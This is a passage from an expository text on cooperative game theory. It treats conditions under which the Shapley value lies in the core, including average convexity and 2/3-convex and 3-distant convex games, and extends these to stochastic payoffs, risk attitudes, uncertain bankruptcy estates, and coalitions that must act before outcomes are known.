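The proof that average convexity suffices is an induction on the number of players. In a random joining order, each of the n players is equally likely to come last. If j comes last, j receives Δⱼ(N), and the others share v(N∖{j}) according to the Shapley value of the game without j. That smaller game is also average convex, so by the induction hypothesis its Shapley value is in its core. Now add up what a coalition S receives. If j is outside S, the members of S get at least v(S) in the smaller game. If j is in S, the remaining members get at least v(S∖{j}). With φ(S) for the total Shapley payment to S,

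n·φ(S) ≥ Σ Δᵢ(N) + Σ v(S∖{i}) + (n − |S|)·v(S), both sums over i in S.

By average convexity, the first sum is at least Σ Δᵢ(S), which equals |S|·v(S) − Σ v(S∖{i}). The terms v(S∖{i}) cancel, leaving n·φ(S) ≥ n·v(S).

Yves Sprumont had arrived at the same class of games in 1990 by a different approach and called them quasiconvex games. He showed that a player's Shapley value in these games never falls as the team grows, so this part of Shapley's theorem also holds for them. Inarra and Usategui found that some production games with increasing returns to scale are average convex.

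In a convex game, every weighting of the joining orders gives an allocation in the core, but average convexity does not guarantee this. A game that is average convex but not convex has at least one marginal vector outside the core, and a sufficiently lopsided weighting gives an allocation as close to that vector as one likes. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (Skoda and Venel, 2022) therefore builds the weights into the condition. If some players are more likely than others to come last, each player's difference Δᵢ(T) − Δᵢ(S) is multiplied by that player's weight. The same induction then shows that the Shapley value with those weights lies in the core.

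Average convexity is also easier to break than ordinary convexity when communication between players is limited. In this setting, players can cooperate only if a chain of links within their coalition connects them. If the links between 1 and 3 and between 1 and 4 are removed in Slikker's game, the pair {1, 4} earns nothing. The marginal contributions of players 1, 2 and 4 then total 27 in their own trio but only 24 in the grand coalition, so the game is no longer average convex. Slikker proved that a network preserves average convexity in every game only if each connected part is either fully linked or a star, with one player at the centre and no links among the others. A much wider class of networks preserves ordinary convexity, including every network without cycles.

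### The exact conditions

The proof of Shapley's theorem compared what each member of a coalition T adds on arrival with what it would add to the earlier members of T alone, and convexity made every comparison favourable. For the Shapley value to be in the core, it is enough that they are favourable on average, and Izawa and Takahashi (1998), in *n 人ゲームの Shapley 値について*, showed that this is also necessary. Their condition is that for every coalition T,

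Σ w(S) · Σ [Δᵢ(S) − Δᵢ(S∩T)] ≥ 0,

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S, the inner one over the players i in both S and T, and w(S) is the weight of S in Shapley's formula.

The condition restates membership of the core because its left side equals φ(T) − v(T). The terms with Δᵢ(S) add up to φ(T) by the definition of the Shapley value. The terms with Δᵢ(S∩T) add up to v(T) because, in any joining order, the contributions of T's members total v(T) when outsiders are ignored.

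In the formula for the exact condition, convexity requires every bracket to be nonnegative, and average convexity requires every inner sum to be nonnegative, since S∩T lies inside S. The exact condition lets a surplus in one group S offset a shortfall in another. Izawa and Takahashi give a three-player game that meets only the exact condition. Single players earn 0, the pair {1, 2} earns 5, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} earn 7 each, and the total is 10. The marginal contributions of players 2 and 3 sum to 14 in their own pair but only 3 + 5 = 8 in the grand coalition, so average convexity fails. The Shapley value is (3, 3, 4), which gives the pairs 6, 7 and 7 and so is just inside the core. In the normalised notation, average convexity is a + b + 2c ≤ 2. Under Dehez and Pacini's measure, it holds in 40 percent of the games with a nonempty core, compared with 30 percent for convexity and 64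 percent for the exact condition.

Inarra and Usategui's own exact condition, written out in Abe and Nakada's *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (2021), uses gains from cooperation instead. For each group S, it considers the gain from joining the part of S inside T to the part outside, v(S) − v(S∩T) − v(S∖T). That gain counts in T's favour if members of T are a larger share of S than of the players left out of S, and against T if they are a smaller share. In the normalised three-player game with T = {2, 3}, the grand coalition's gain of 1 − c counts for T, and the gains a and b, which players 2 and 3 each make separately with player 1, count against it. The condition is again 4(1 − c) ≥ a + b.

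A stricter demand is that the Shapley value be in the core for every team, including the full one. In *Convexity versus average convexity* (1996), Marin-Solano and Rafels Pallarola identified when this holds, using the potential that Hart and Mas-Colell had introduced. The potential assigns a number P(S) to every team S, with P(∅) = 0, such that each member's Shapley value in S equals P(S) − P(S∖{i}). P is itself a game, and it is average convex when the Shapley payments within any team S, which add up to v(S), are no more than what the same players receive in any larger team T. This is the core condition for T. So the Shapley value is in the core for every team exactly when P is average convex, and no player's payment ever falls as the team grows exactly when P is convex. The first property does not imply the second. In Izawa and Takahashi's game, every team's payments are in its core, but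 player 1 receives 3½ when working with player 3 alone and only 3 once player 2 has joined.

Checking these conditions has an odd cost structure. For ten players, convexity takes 11,520 inequalities. Average convexity, tested directly on every pair of nested coalitions, takes 57,002. The shortcut of adding one player at a time no longer works, because each step would compare sums over different groups. The weakest condition is the cheapest to check, because one can compute the Shapley value from 5,120 contributions and compare it with the worths of the 1,022 smaller coalitions. For a single game with a complete table of worths, then, there is little point in testing for convexity of either kind. Those conditions are worth having when someone can prove them for a whole family of games from its structure, with no table at all. (If the worths are only estimates, approximate versions of convexity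 come into play, which a later section takes up.)

Abe and Nakada object that the exact conditions are too complicated to yield much insight, and they show how to construct the same games instead. They start from the game in which every coalition is worth the sum of its members' Shapley payments. They then lower the worths of the smaller coalitions, by any nonnegative amounts, in fixed patterns that leave the Shapley value unchanged. There is one pattern for each minimal balanced collection, and every game with its Shapley value in the core arises in this way. For Izawa and Takahashi's game, the starting payments are 3, 3 and 4. Lowering all three single players by 3, and then player 3 and the pair {1, 2} by 1 each, leaves the singles worth 0 and the pairs worth 5, 7 and 7. With three players there are only five patterns, but nobody has an explicit list for every number of players.

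### Games that are 2/3-convex

Two papers of November 2026 relax convexity by letting the inequality on unions and intersections fail for a few pairs of coalitions, instead of averaging it. In a 2/3-convex game, among any three coalitions, at least two of the three pairs satisfy the inequality. A coalition can therefore violate the inequality with at most one other.

Bando and colleagues proved that every such game has a marginal vector in its core. They build the joining order from the back, putting any player last and considering two candidates for the place before. The coalition of everyone except the last player can fail the inequality with at most one other coalition, so the last player would gain nothing by moving ahead of at least one of the candidates. Continuing towards the front, with extra care over the first three places, produces an order in which no player would gain by moving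 up one place. In these games, that is enough to put the marginal vector in the core. The number of worths the method looks up grows linearly with the number of players.

The Shapley value averages payoffs over all the orders in which players can join, including orders whose payoffs lie outside the core, so it can lie outside the core too. In Bando and colleagues' example, a design firm and a manufacturer use incompatible technical standards, and a systems integrator can reconcile them. All three together earn 1. The design firm and the manufacturer without the integrator lose 3, and every other coalition earns 0. If the design firm joins first, the integrator second and the manufacturer last, the manufacturer receives 1 and the other two receive nothing. This division is in the core, as is every nonnegative division of 1. The Shapley value gives the integrator 4/3 and each of the other two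 −1/6, although either of them would earn 0 alone.

The failure doesn't depend on the two firms having to carry out a project that loses 3, although the game would be convex if they could decline it. The glove market is superadditive, and the convexity inequality fails there only for the coalitions {1, 3} and {2, 3}. It is therefore 2/3-convex, but its Shapley value lies outside the core.

In other 2/3-convex games the Shapley value lies in the core. Bando and colleagues model a rule of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe under which two states in a dispute cannot veto a decision sending them to conciliation. Suppose there is one other state, and the decision is worth 5 if nobody objects, 4 if one disputant objects and 1 if both do. The game is not convex, because convexity would require 5 + 1 to be at least 4 + 4. The Shapley value gives the disputants 5/6 each and the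 third state 3⅓, so a disputant and the third state receive 4⅙ together, slightly more than the 4 they could secure without the other disputant.

In the normalised three-player notation, a superadditive game is 2/3-convex when a + c ≤ 1, which holds in 60 percent of the games with a nonempty core. The Shapley value lies in the core in a similar share of these games, 64 percent, but neither condition implies the other. The glove market is 2/3-convex but its Shapley value is outside the core, while Izawa and Takahashi's game has its Shapley value in the core but is not 2/3-convex.

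### Games that are 3-distant convex

A game is 3-distant convex if the convexity inequality holds for every two coalitions that differ in at least three players. The inequality can then fail only for two coalitions that differ by swapping one player for another, such as {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Every 2/3-convex game is 3-distant convex, and so is every superadditive game with three players. The three-player majority game is therefore 3-distant convex, and its core is empty.

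For these games a single inequality decides whether the core is empty. Bando and colleagues proved that it is nonempty exactly when

v(N) ≥ [v(N∖{1}) + … + v(N∖{n})] / (n − 1).

This is the Bondareva–Shapley inequality for the balanced collection of coalitions that lack exactly one player, and it involves only n + 1 worths. Equivalently, the players' contributions on arriving last must add up to at least v(N). The proof starts from a system of balancing weights with the largest possible weighted sum of worths. If two coalitions in it differ in three or more players, weight can move from them to their union and intersection without lowering the sum. Repeating this leaves coalitions that are nested or one substitution apart, and a counting argument then removes all but the grand coalition and those that lack a single player.

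A nonempty core in this class may contain no marginal vector. If single players earn 0, pairs earn 2 and all three players earn 3, the only core division is (1, 1, 1), but every marginal vector gives the players 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The Shapley value, which averages the marginal vectors, is (1, 1, 1), so it is in the core although none of them are. In the glove market, by contrast, a marginal vector is in the core but the Shapley value is not.

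Mergers are one source of such games. Bando and colleagues consider firms that compete on price, where a coalition is a merger that lowers its members' unit cost. With four firms, a unit cost of 2 and their values for the other parameters, the game is convex when merging saves at most about 0.80 per unit, and 3-distant convex when it saves at most about 1.68. The firms are identical, so the Shapley value is an equal split, which is in the core throughout both ranges.

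Fixed costs of cooperation are another source. Suppose that in the warehouse every team of two or more players pays a coordination cost k. The game is convex only while k is at most 2, because above 2 player 3 and either of the others earn less together than apart. Each player pays k/3 of the cost under the Shapley value, which stays in the core until k reaches 8, when player 3 receives only the 4 that player 3 could earn alone. When k is between 8 and 12, the core is still nonempty, but players 1 and 2 have to pay a larger share of the cost.

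## Coalitions with random payoffs

Every worth so far has been a fixed number. In practice a coalition's earnings often depend on prices, weather or luck, and its members may have to agree on a division before they know how much there is to divide. Charnes and Granot introduced this to cooperative game theory in the 1970s by making each worth v(S) a random variable with a known distribution. In *Coalitional and Chance-Constrained Solutions to n-Person Games, II* (1977), they split payment into two steps. Before the outcome is known, the grand coalition promises each player an amount, and the promises add up to a chosen quantile of v(N), such as its median. Once the players know v(N), they adjust the promises to add up to it. The simplest adjustment, which Grabisch and Lorenzini trace to Granot's *Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form* (1977), multiplies every promise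 by the same factor.

To choose the promises, Charnes and Granot measure a coalition's complaint by the probability that it would earn more on its own than its members were promised in total. They pick the promises that minimize the largest complaint, then the next largest, and so on.

### The expected game

Much of the theory of fixed worths carries over if the players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected payoffs. Suppose they also agree on the probabilities, and that no coalition has any decision to make that could depend on the outcome. Write v_ω for the game that arises in outcome ω and π(ω) for its probability. The expected game is

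V(S) = Σ π(ω) v_ω(S), summing over all outcomes ω.

A contract fixes in advance what each player receives in each outcome. A coalition S that leaves can offer its members V(S) in expectation, split however it likes. *Bayesian Coalitional Games* (Ieong and Shoham, 2008) shows that no coalition can do better by leaving a contract if and only if every coalition S gets at least V(S) in expectation, which means the expected payments lie in the core of V.

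Suppose every possible game is convex. For two coalitions S and T, call v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) − v(S) − v(T) the slack in the convexity inequality. The slack in V is the average of the slacks in the possible games. These are all nonnegative, so their average is too, and V is convex. The Shapley value is a sum of worths with fixed coefficients, so the Shapley value of V is the average of the Shapley values of the possible games. A team can therefore wait for the outcome, pay the Shapley value of whichever game occurs, and know in advance that the expected payments lie in the core of V.

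The argument does not require the worths of different coalitions to be independent, because V(S) depends only on the distribution of v(S).

Averaging also preserves any other condition that consists of linear inequalities between worths, such as average convexity, 3-distant convexity, or the requirement that the Shapley value be in the core. But 2/3-convexity allows a few inequalities to fail without fixing which ones, so averaging can break it. Consider a three-player glove market in which the scarce glove belongs to player 1 or player 3, each with probability 1/2. Both possible games are 2/3-convex. In the expected game, the pair {1, 3} is worth 1 and the other two pairs are worth 1/2, so {1, 3} violates the convexity inequality with each of the other pairs, and 2/3-convexity allows only one violation here.

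### A task that may need only two agents

Three agents face a task worth 1. With probability p, any two of them can complete it, and otherwise it takes all three. The expected worth is 0 for a single agent, p for a pair and 1 for all three.

The convexity inequality for two overlapping pairs is 1 + 0 ≥ p + p, so the expected game is convex up to p = 1/2. The Shapley value gives each player 1/3. A pair therefore gets 2/3 and can expect p by leaving, so the Shapley value is in the core up to p = 2/3. For larger p the core is empty, by the Bondareva–Shapley condition for three players.

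One of the two possible games here is the majority game, which is not convex and has an empty core. The expected game can still be convex because the other possible game satisfies the convexity inequality with slack. For two overlapping pairs, the slack is 1 if the task needs everyone and −1 if two players suffice, which averages to 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that two suffice. The expected game is therefore convex when p ≤ 1/2, so convexity in every outcome is sufficient for convexity in expectation but not necessary.

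With Charnes and Granot's measure of complaint, the procedure oddly ranks promising the whole 1 to a single agent above an equal split in this example. A pair promised less than 1 in total would earn more by itself with probability p, so its complaint is p whether the promises total 0.99 or nothing. The equal split leaves three pairs with this complaint, while promising everything to one agent leaves only one. Granot's proof that the procedure has a unique answer doesn't cover this example, because it assumes strictly increasing distribution functions and the example has only two outcomes. But the odd result comes from the measure, which depends on how often a coalition would regret staying and not on how much more it would have earned by leaving.

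Grabisch and Lorenzini's model covers agents who know p only roughly. The players share a belief function, a generalisation of a probability distribution that can leave some weight uncommitted between outcomes. Their definition of convexity uses the upper expectation for S and T and the lower expectation for S∪T and S∩T, so the inequality must hold under the least favourable reading of the evidence. They proved that if a game is convex in this sense, every joining order gives a contract in the core. For the task, the condition is that the highest value the agents allow for p is at most 1/2.

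### Attitudes to risk

Risk aversion can make agents less willing to leave a team. In the task example, the three agents together earn 1 for certain, while a pair that leaves earns 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Suppose each agent has the utility function √x. If a pair splits its winnings, an agent who receives a share s with probability p has expected utility p√s, the same as from a sure p²s. A pair is then worth p² in sure money instead of p. The game is convex up to p ≈ 0.71, and the equal split stays in the core up to p ≈ 0.82.

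When the grand coalition's own income is random, somebody has to bear the risk, and the way the players share it becomes part of the bargain. In the model of Suijs and Borm (1999), in *Stochastic cooperative games*, a coalition S earns a random amount X_S, and member i receives

dᵢ + rᵢX_S.

The rᵢ are nonnegative fractions that add up to 1, and the dᵢ are cash transfers whose sum is at most 0. A cautious member can thus take a small fraction of the income and some cash from a bolder one. In *Cooperative Games with Stochastic Payoffs* (1996), the same two economists assumed that players can assign any random payoff a sure amount, called its deterministic equivalent. They showed that the core is nonempty exactly when an associated game whose payoffs are ordinary numbers has a nonempty core.

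Suppose, for example, that each player judges an income by its 10 percent quantile, the level that the income falls short of one time in ten. If X_S has the quantile q, then dᵢ + rᵢX_S has the quantile dᵢ + rᵢq. These add up to q when the transfers cancel, so S is worth q. For a normally distributed income with mean μ and standard deviation σ, q is about μ − 1.28σ. Let each of n players have such an income, independent of the others. A pool of k players has mean kμ and standard deviation σ√k, so the k-th player to join adds

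μ − 1.28σ(√k − √(k−1)).

The bracket shrinks as k grows, so the game is convex and the Shapley value is in its core. If the players cared only about expected income, each would add μ to any coalition and nobody would gain by pooling.

Correlation made no difference to the expected game, but here it can make the game non-convex. Let player 1's income rise exactly when the incomes of players 2 and 3 fall, with the same mean and standard deviation for all three, and let 1.28σ be 10. Player 1 and either of the others together face no risk, so pooling gains them 20. Players 2 and 3 gain nothing by pooling. All three together still carry the risk of one player, so their gain over staying apart is again 20. These gains form the glove market, with player 1 as the owner of the scarce glove, so the Shapley value lies outside the core.

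Differences in boldness have a similar effect. When players use different quantiles, the boldest member of a coalition can take on all the risk, and the coalition's worth is the highest quantile among its members. If one cautious player has a risky income and two bold players could each insure it, the gains from insurance again form a glove market.

Konyukhovskiy and Malova point out in *Stochastic Cooperative Games Application to the Analysis of Economic Agent's Interaction* that the quantile of the sum of two incomes can differ from the sum of their quantiles, whereas expectations always add. Suppose two players do nothing but pool their incomes, and each independently earns 10 with probability 0.96 and nothing otherwise. Judged by the 5 percent quantile, each income is worth 10, because it fails only 4 percent of the time. At least one of the two fails almost 8 percent of the time, so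 the pool is worth 10 rather than 20, and the game is not even superadditive.

A coalition may not know how risk-averse its members are. Ryzák and Černý (2024), in *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players and application to multiple newsvendors*, therefore compare payoffs by second-order stochastic dominance, a partial ranking on which all risk-averse players agree. For uniformly distributed games, they relate the resulting core to the cores of two ordinary games. This core is nonempty if both games are balanced and one is convex, but these conditions are not necessary.

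### Three definitions of convexity

When incomes are random and preferences are arbitrary, no single number measures what a player adds to a coalition, so "a player adds more to a larger coalition" no longer has an obvious meaning. Suijs and Borm restate it in terms of the offers under which a group can join a coalition. They consider a coalition S inside a larger coalition T, and a group U outside both. The game is convex if, whenever U can join S on terms that leave every member of S at least as well off as before, U can also join T on terms that leave every member of T at least as well off as before and every member of U at least as well off as with S.

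They proved that a game with this property has a nonempty core. To do so, they built a marginal vector by adding players one at a time in a given order, and showed that no coalition can block it. Ichiishi proved the converse for ordinary games, which is that a game is convex if all its marginal vectors are in the core. This converse fails when payoffs are random, because all the marginal vectors can be in the core of a game that is not convex.

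Timmer, Borm and Tijs, in *Convexity in Stochastic Cooperative Situations*, leave out the cash transfers, which they consider unrealistic in some settings, such as when creditors divide a bankrupt firm's portfolio. Each player receives a multiple of the coalition's income, and the multiples add up to 1. When a newcomer joins, each earlier member gets the multiple of the new income that it finds exactly as good as what it had, and the newcomer takes the rest. Repeating this until the grand coalition forms gives a marginal vector, and the Shapley value is again the average of these vectors over all orders of joining.

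Timmer and colleagues define three kinds of convexity, all equivalent when the worths are fixed numbers. A game is coalitional-merge convex if it meets a condition like that of Suijs and Borm, with groups as newcomers. It is individual-merge convex if the condition holds for single newcomers, and marginal convex if all the marginal vectors are in the core. Coalitional-merge convexity implies individual-merge convexity, which implies marginal convexity. With three players, coalitional-merge and individual-merge convexity coincide. Timmer and colleagues could not settle whether the two also coincide with four or more.

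Marginal convexity is strictly weaker. In one of their examples, single players earn 0, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} earn 3, 2 and 6 for certain, and the whole team earns a random amount between 5 and 15. Player 1 is cautious and values the team's income at 6, while player 2 values it at 10 and player 3 at 14. All six marginal vectors are in the core. But suppose player 2 gets all 6 in the pair {2, 3}, and player 1 could get all 3 by joining player 2 alone. If player 1 instead joins {2, 3}, player 1 needs half of the team's income to match the 3 and player 2 needs three fifths of it to match the 6, which together is more than the whole income.

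The Shapley value lies in the core under any of the three definitions, as long as each player values a multiple of a random payoff in proportion to the size of the multiple. Players who go by expectations or quantiles do this. The core is then a convex set, so it contains the average of any of its points.

The argument fails without proportionality. Timmer and colleagues give a three-player example in which single players earn nothing, every pair earns 1, and all three together earn a random amount between 2 and 3. Players 1 and 3 value a random payoff at its expected value. Player 2 considers half of the team's income equivalent to a sure 1, but places very little value on smaller fractions. All the marginal vectors are in the core, which consists of two separate pieces. The Shapley value lies between these pieces and gives player 2 a fraction of 11/30. Player 2 values this fraction at only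 about 0.16, and player 1 values its own fraction of 19/60 at about 0.79. The sum is less than the 1 that they could earn as a pair.

Bankruptcy games can also lose their convexity when claimants have different attitudes to risk. Timmer and colleagues take claims of 200, 180 and 100 on an estate that will turn out to be 200, 300 or 400, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If all three claimants judge random payoffs by their expectations, the game is convex in all three senses. If claimants 2 and 3 instead use the 75 and 90 percent quantiles, the marginal vectors for the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 are no longer in the core, and the game is not convex in any of the three senses. The Shapley value, which gives the claimants about 35, 44 and 21 percent of the estate, is still in the core.

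### Before and after the outcome

The expected game describes a team that signs a contract before the outcome is known and keeps it. Ieong and Shoham distinguish this ex ante case from the ex post case, in which a coalition may compare what it gets with what it could earn once the outcome is known. A contract is in their ex post core if its payments are in the core of the game in every possible outcome. For risk-neutral players, any such contract is also in the ex ante core, because core conditions that hold in every outcome also hold on average.

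Their example has two agents and five possible worlds. The contract pays agent 2 exactly 3 in every world and leaves the rest to agent 1. Agent 1 is risk-neutral and expects 4.0, against 3.1 alone. Agent 2 would also average 3.1 alone, but it dislikes variance and values that gamble at only 2.6, so it prefers the sure 3. The contract is in the ex ante core. In one world, however, agent 1 receives 3 but could have earned 5 alone. No contract could give both agents at least what they earn alone in that world, because they earn 5 and 2 separately but only 6 together.

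In the task example, the Shapley value is in the ex ante core for p up to 2/3, but the ex post core is empty for every positive p. When two agents turn out to be enough, the game is the majority game, and some pair will want to leave however the contract divides the payoff. A team that relies on the expected game therefore needs a way to enforce the contract when this happens.

One cannot tell from the expected game whether this problem will arise. The task that any two agents can do with probability 1/3 has the same expected game as a task that always needs one particular pair, equally likely to be {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}. In both, a pair's expected worth is 1/3 and the team's is 1. But in the second task, every possible game is a unanimity game and therefore convex. The Shapley value of the game that occurs pays 1/2 to each of the two agents who were needed, and nobody has a reason to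 leave even once the game is known.

That division works because the payments depend on the outcome. *Robust Stable Payoff Distribution in Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Doan and Nguyen, 2014) instead has the players fix their percentages in advance and apply them to whatever the total turns out to be. The percentages are stable in every outcome exactly when they lie in the core of a worst-case game, in which a coalition's worth is the largest fraction of the total that it could earn in any outcome. In the task that needs one particular pair, every possible game is convex, but taking the worst case, unlike averaging, need not preserve convexity. Every pair could earn the whole total in some outcome, so the worst-case game is the majority game. Its core is empty, so no fixed percentages are stable in every outcome.

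Konyukhovskiy and Malova require stability only with a given probability. For each coalition, the promised amount must have a probability of at least α of matching or exceeding what the coalition would have earned. The set of acceptable promises shrinks as α rises. When any two agents suffice with probability p, the equal split is acceptable for every α up to 1 − p, and no division is acceptable for higher α.

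Between the two extremes, each agent may have partial information about the outcome. Ieong and Shoham point out that an agent's consent to a contract can then reveal what that agent knows. Suppose agent 2 can tell which of two worlds has occurred, agent 1 cannot, and a proposed new contract suits agent 2 in only one of them. If agent 2 accepts, agent 1 can infer which world has occurred and should judge the contract by its payoff in that world.

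### Agreements without enforcement

A contract that depends on the outcome cannot be enforced if a court cannot verify which outcome occurred. Habis and Herings (2010), in *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, study what players can agree on in that case. Suppose two risk-averse players earn 1 together in each of two equally likely states. Player 1 could earn the 1 alone in state 1, and player 2 could earn it alone in state 2. Both would like to share equally in both states. But once the state is known, the player who could earn the 1 alone will refuse to share, so the only agreement that lasts gives the 1 to player 1 in state 1 and to player 2 in state 2.

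Under their solution, the weak sequential core, an objection counts only if it is credible, meaning that no smaller group within the objecting coalition would make a credible objection of its own, now or later. Habis and Herings proved that a division belongs to the weak sequential core when it passes two tests. First, the payments in every state must be in the core of that state's game. Second, no coalition, including the grand coalition, can give all its members higher expected utility by choosing, in each state, payments from the core of the game restricted to its members.

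The weak sequential core can be empty even when every state has a core division. In one of their examples, the only core division is (10, 130, 10) in one state and (130, 10, 10) in the other. Players 1 and 2 could instead earn 140 together in either state and take 70 each. They are risk-averse, so they prefer this to a gamble between 10 and 130, and neither could do better alone once the state is known.

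If the game in every state is convex, the weak sequential core is never empty. Fix one joining order for all states and, in each state, pay each player its marginal contribution in that order. By Shapley's theorem, these payments are in the core of each state's game, so only the second test remains. Take any coalition C, and let i be its last member to arrive. In any core division of C's own game, i gets at most what it adds to the rest of C. By convexity, this is no more than i added on arrival, when the rest of C and perhaps others were already there. So i is no better off in any state and, whatever the players' attitudes to risk, C has no objection that benefits all its members.

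It does not cover the Shapley value, because the player with nothing to gain is the last to arrive, and the Shapley value averages over orders of arrival with different last players.

### Bankruptcy with an uncertain estate

Habis and Herings (2012), in *Stochastic Bankruptcy Games*, tested the standard rules for dividing an estate, and the Shapley value is one of those that fail. In bankruptcy games it is the average of first-come, first-served payments, known as the random arrival rule. Three claimants are owed 100, 200 and 300, and the estate is equally likely to be 100, 200 or 300. All three have the utility function 1000x − x², which makes them mildly risk-averse. The game is convex in every state, so the random arrival rule is always in the core once the size of the estate is known. Beforehand, however, all three claimants prefer a different division:

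| Estate | Random arrival rule (Shapley value) | Division that all three prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 29, 34, 37 |
| 200 | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 29, 83, 88 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 60, 100, 140 |

Claimant 3 gives up 10 when the estate is large and gets a little more when it is small. Claimant 1 takes the other side of the exchange and gets a slightly higher average payoff in return. The preferred division is also in the core in every state, so nobody would go back on it later.

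Every coalition of one or two claimants would do far worse on its own. Only all three claimants together have an objection, because they can share the risk better than the random arrival rule does. Converted into sure money, their gains add up to only about half a unit, on an estate that averages 200. If the claimants were risk-neutral, there would be no objection, because the payments are in the core in every state and so no coalition could raise its members' total expected payment.

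Habis and Herings found similar objections to the proportional rule, the adjusted proportional rule, the Talmud rule and the rule that equalises losses. Only the constrained equal awards rule avoided them. It pays every claimant the same amount, up to its claim, so in the example it splits every estate equally. They proved that its division is always in the weak sequential core when all claimants have the same concave utility function. In each state it divides the estate as equally as the claims allow. For such claimants this gives the largest total utility of any core division, so no other core division can make everyone better off.

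The drawback of equal awards is that a claimant owed 300 gets no more than one owed 100. The result also depends on the claimants being equally cautious. If the claimant owed 300 were risk-neutral, it could accept less from the small estate in return for slightly more from the large one, and all three claimants would prefer this to equal awards.

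## When a coalition must act before the outcome is known

In the games with random payoffs, a coalition's earnings depended on chance, and its members only had to agree on how to share them. Often the members must also make a decision before they know the outcome, as when shops order stock before they know how many customers will come, or wind farms sell tomorrow's power before they know how windy it will be. Each coalition then chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff, and that expected payoff is its worth. The result is an induced game, which is a cooperative game where each coalition's worth comes from choosing its best plan in some environment.

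Suppose coalition S earns u_ω(S, a) if it follows plan a and the outcome is ω, which has probability π(ω). If S could wait for the outcome before choosing, its expected worth would be

Σ π(ω) · maxₐ u_ω(S, a).

If S must choose first, its worth is

maxₐ Σ π(ω) · u_ω(S, a).

The upper formula averages ordinary games, so it gives a convex game whenever the game in every outcome is convex. This argument does not cover the lower formula, because there a coalition must choose one plan for all outcomes. The lower worth never exceeds the upper one, and the gap between them is the most that a risk-neutral coalition would pay to learn the outcome in advance. Because this gap differs between coalitions, the lower game can fail to be convex and can even have an empty core.

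### Three shops and one order

A unit of stock costs 1/2 and sells for 1, and leftover units are worthless. There are two equally likely states. In state A, shops 1 and 2 have one customer each and shop 3 has none. In state B, shop 3 has one customer and the other two have none. Shops that cooperate place a joint order and can sell any unit to any member's customer.

If the shops knew the state before ordering, each customer would bring a profit of 1/2, whichever coalition the shop belonged to. A coalition would then earn exactly what its members earn separately, so the game would be additive, and therefore convex, in both states. Each shop's expected profit would be 1/4.

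When the shops have to order first, a unit that sells in only one state brings in 1/2 on average and costs 1/2, so it earns nothing. A unit that sells in both states earns 1/2. A coalition's worth is therefore half the smaller of its two possible demands:

| Coalition | Demand in state A | Demand in state B | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0 | 0 |
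| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

This is the glove market at half scale, with shop 3 as the owner of the scarce glove. The Shapley value is (1/12, 1/12, 1/3), so shops 1 and 3 together receive 5/12, although they could earn 1/2 on their own. The only core division gives the whole 1/2 to shop 3.

Knowing the state in advance would be worth 1/4 to shop 3 alone but nothing to shops 1 and 3 together, because their joint demand is always 1. Shop 2 removes uncertainty about total demand when it joins shop 3, but creates it when it joins shops 1 and 3. Shop 2 therefore contributes less to the larger coalition, so the game is not convex.

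The example also works when the cost isn't 1/2 or the odds aren't even. If a unit costs c and state A has probability p, the worths are an additive game plus the glove market multiplied by the smallest of c, 1 − c, p and 1 − p. Adding an additive game shifts the core and the Shapley value by the same amounts, so the Shapley value is outside the core whenever this multiplier is positive, which means that stock costs something, a sale makes a profit and both states are possible.

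### Three guards and two doors

Each of many identical sites has two doors, and a thief will try one of them. A security firm can buy a contract for a site for 1. The contract pays 2 if one of the firm's guards is at the door the thief tries, and nothing otherwise. Each guard can cover one door, and there are more sites than guards.

If the guards knew which door the thief would try, each would earn 2 − 1 = 1 alone, and cooperation would add nothing. Now suppose they don't know, and one door is the thief's choice with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. A single guard stands at the likelier door and expects 2q − 1. Two guards who cover both doors of one site earn 1 for certain. If a coalition of k guards forms j such pairs and sends everyone else to a site of their own, it expects

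j + (k − 2j)(2q − 1) = k(2q − 1) + j(3 − 4q).

When q is at least 3/4, the last term is never positive, so the guards gain nothing by pairing up. The game is then additive, and each guard is worth 2q − 1. When q is below 3/4, a coalition should form as many pairs as it can. One guard is then worth 2q − 1, two are worth 1, and three are worth 1 + (2q − 1) = 2q.

By the Bondareva–Shapley condition, the core is nonempty only if the total worth of the three pairs, which is 3, is at most 4q, twice the worth of the grand coalition. The core is therefore empty for 1/2 ≤ q < 3/4. At even odds, one guard alone is worth 0, while two or three guards are worth 1. This is the majority game, since any two guards can do the job without the third.

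With more guards, the core can be empty only if their number is odd. An even team can pay each guard 1/2, and no coalition can do better by leaving. An odd team of any size would need an outside subsidy of 3/2 − 2q to make the core nonempty. At even odds, three guards earn 1 and would need 1.5 to stay together, while 101 guards earn 50 and would need 50.5.

### Why pooling keeps the core nonempty

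In both the shops' game and the guards' game, a coalition must act before it knows the outcome, but only the shops' game has a nonempty core. This is because stock can be split and guards cannot. Suppose the guards could work half-day shifts under contracts that cost and pay half as much. Guards 1 and 2 could take the first shift, guards 1 and 3 the second, and guards 2 and 3 the third. Each would work one full day, and at even odds the three shifts would earn 3/2 in total. A guard alone would still be worth 0 and a pair 1, so the core would contain only (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The game still wouldn't be convex, because the second guard to join would add 1 and the third only 1/2.

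The shift plan is one of the timetables in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. If the grand coalition can carry out every such timetable by mixing the coalitions' plans in the right proportions, no timetable can produce more value than the grand coalition, so the core is nonempty.

Özen, Slikker and Norde (2007), in *A General Framework for Cooperation under Uncertainty*, turned this into a general theorem. In their model, a coalition first chooses a strategy, such as an order, then learns the outcome and takes a second action, such as sending the stock to the shops that need it. They assume that mixing coalitions' strategies and second actions with balancing weights gives a plan that the larger coalition can carry out. They also assume that each player's revenue is concave in what the player receives, and that costs are convex and scale in proportion. Then the game is totally balanced, meaning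 that the game restricted to any coalition has a nonempty core.

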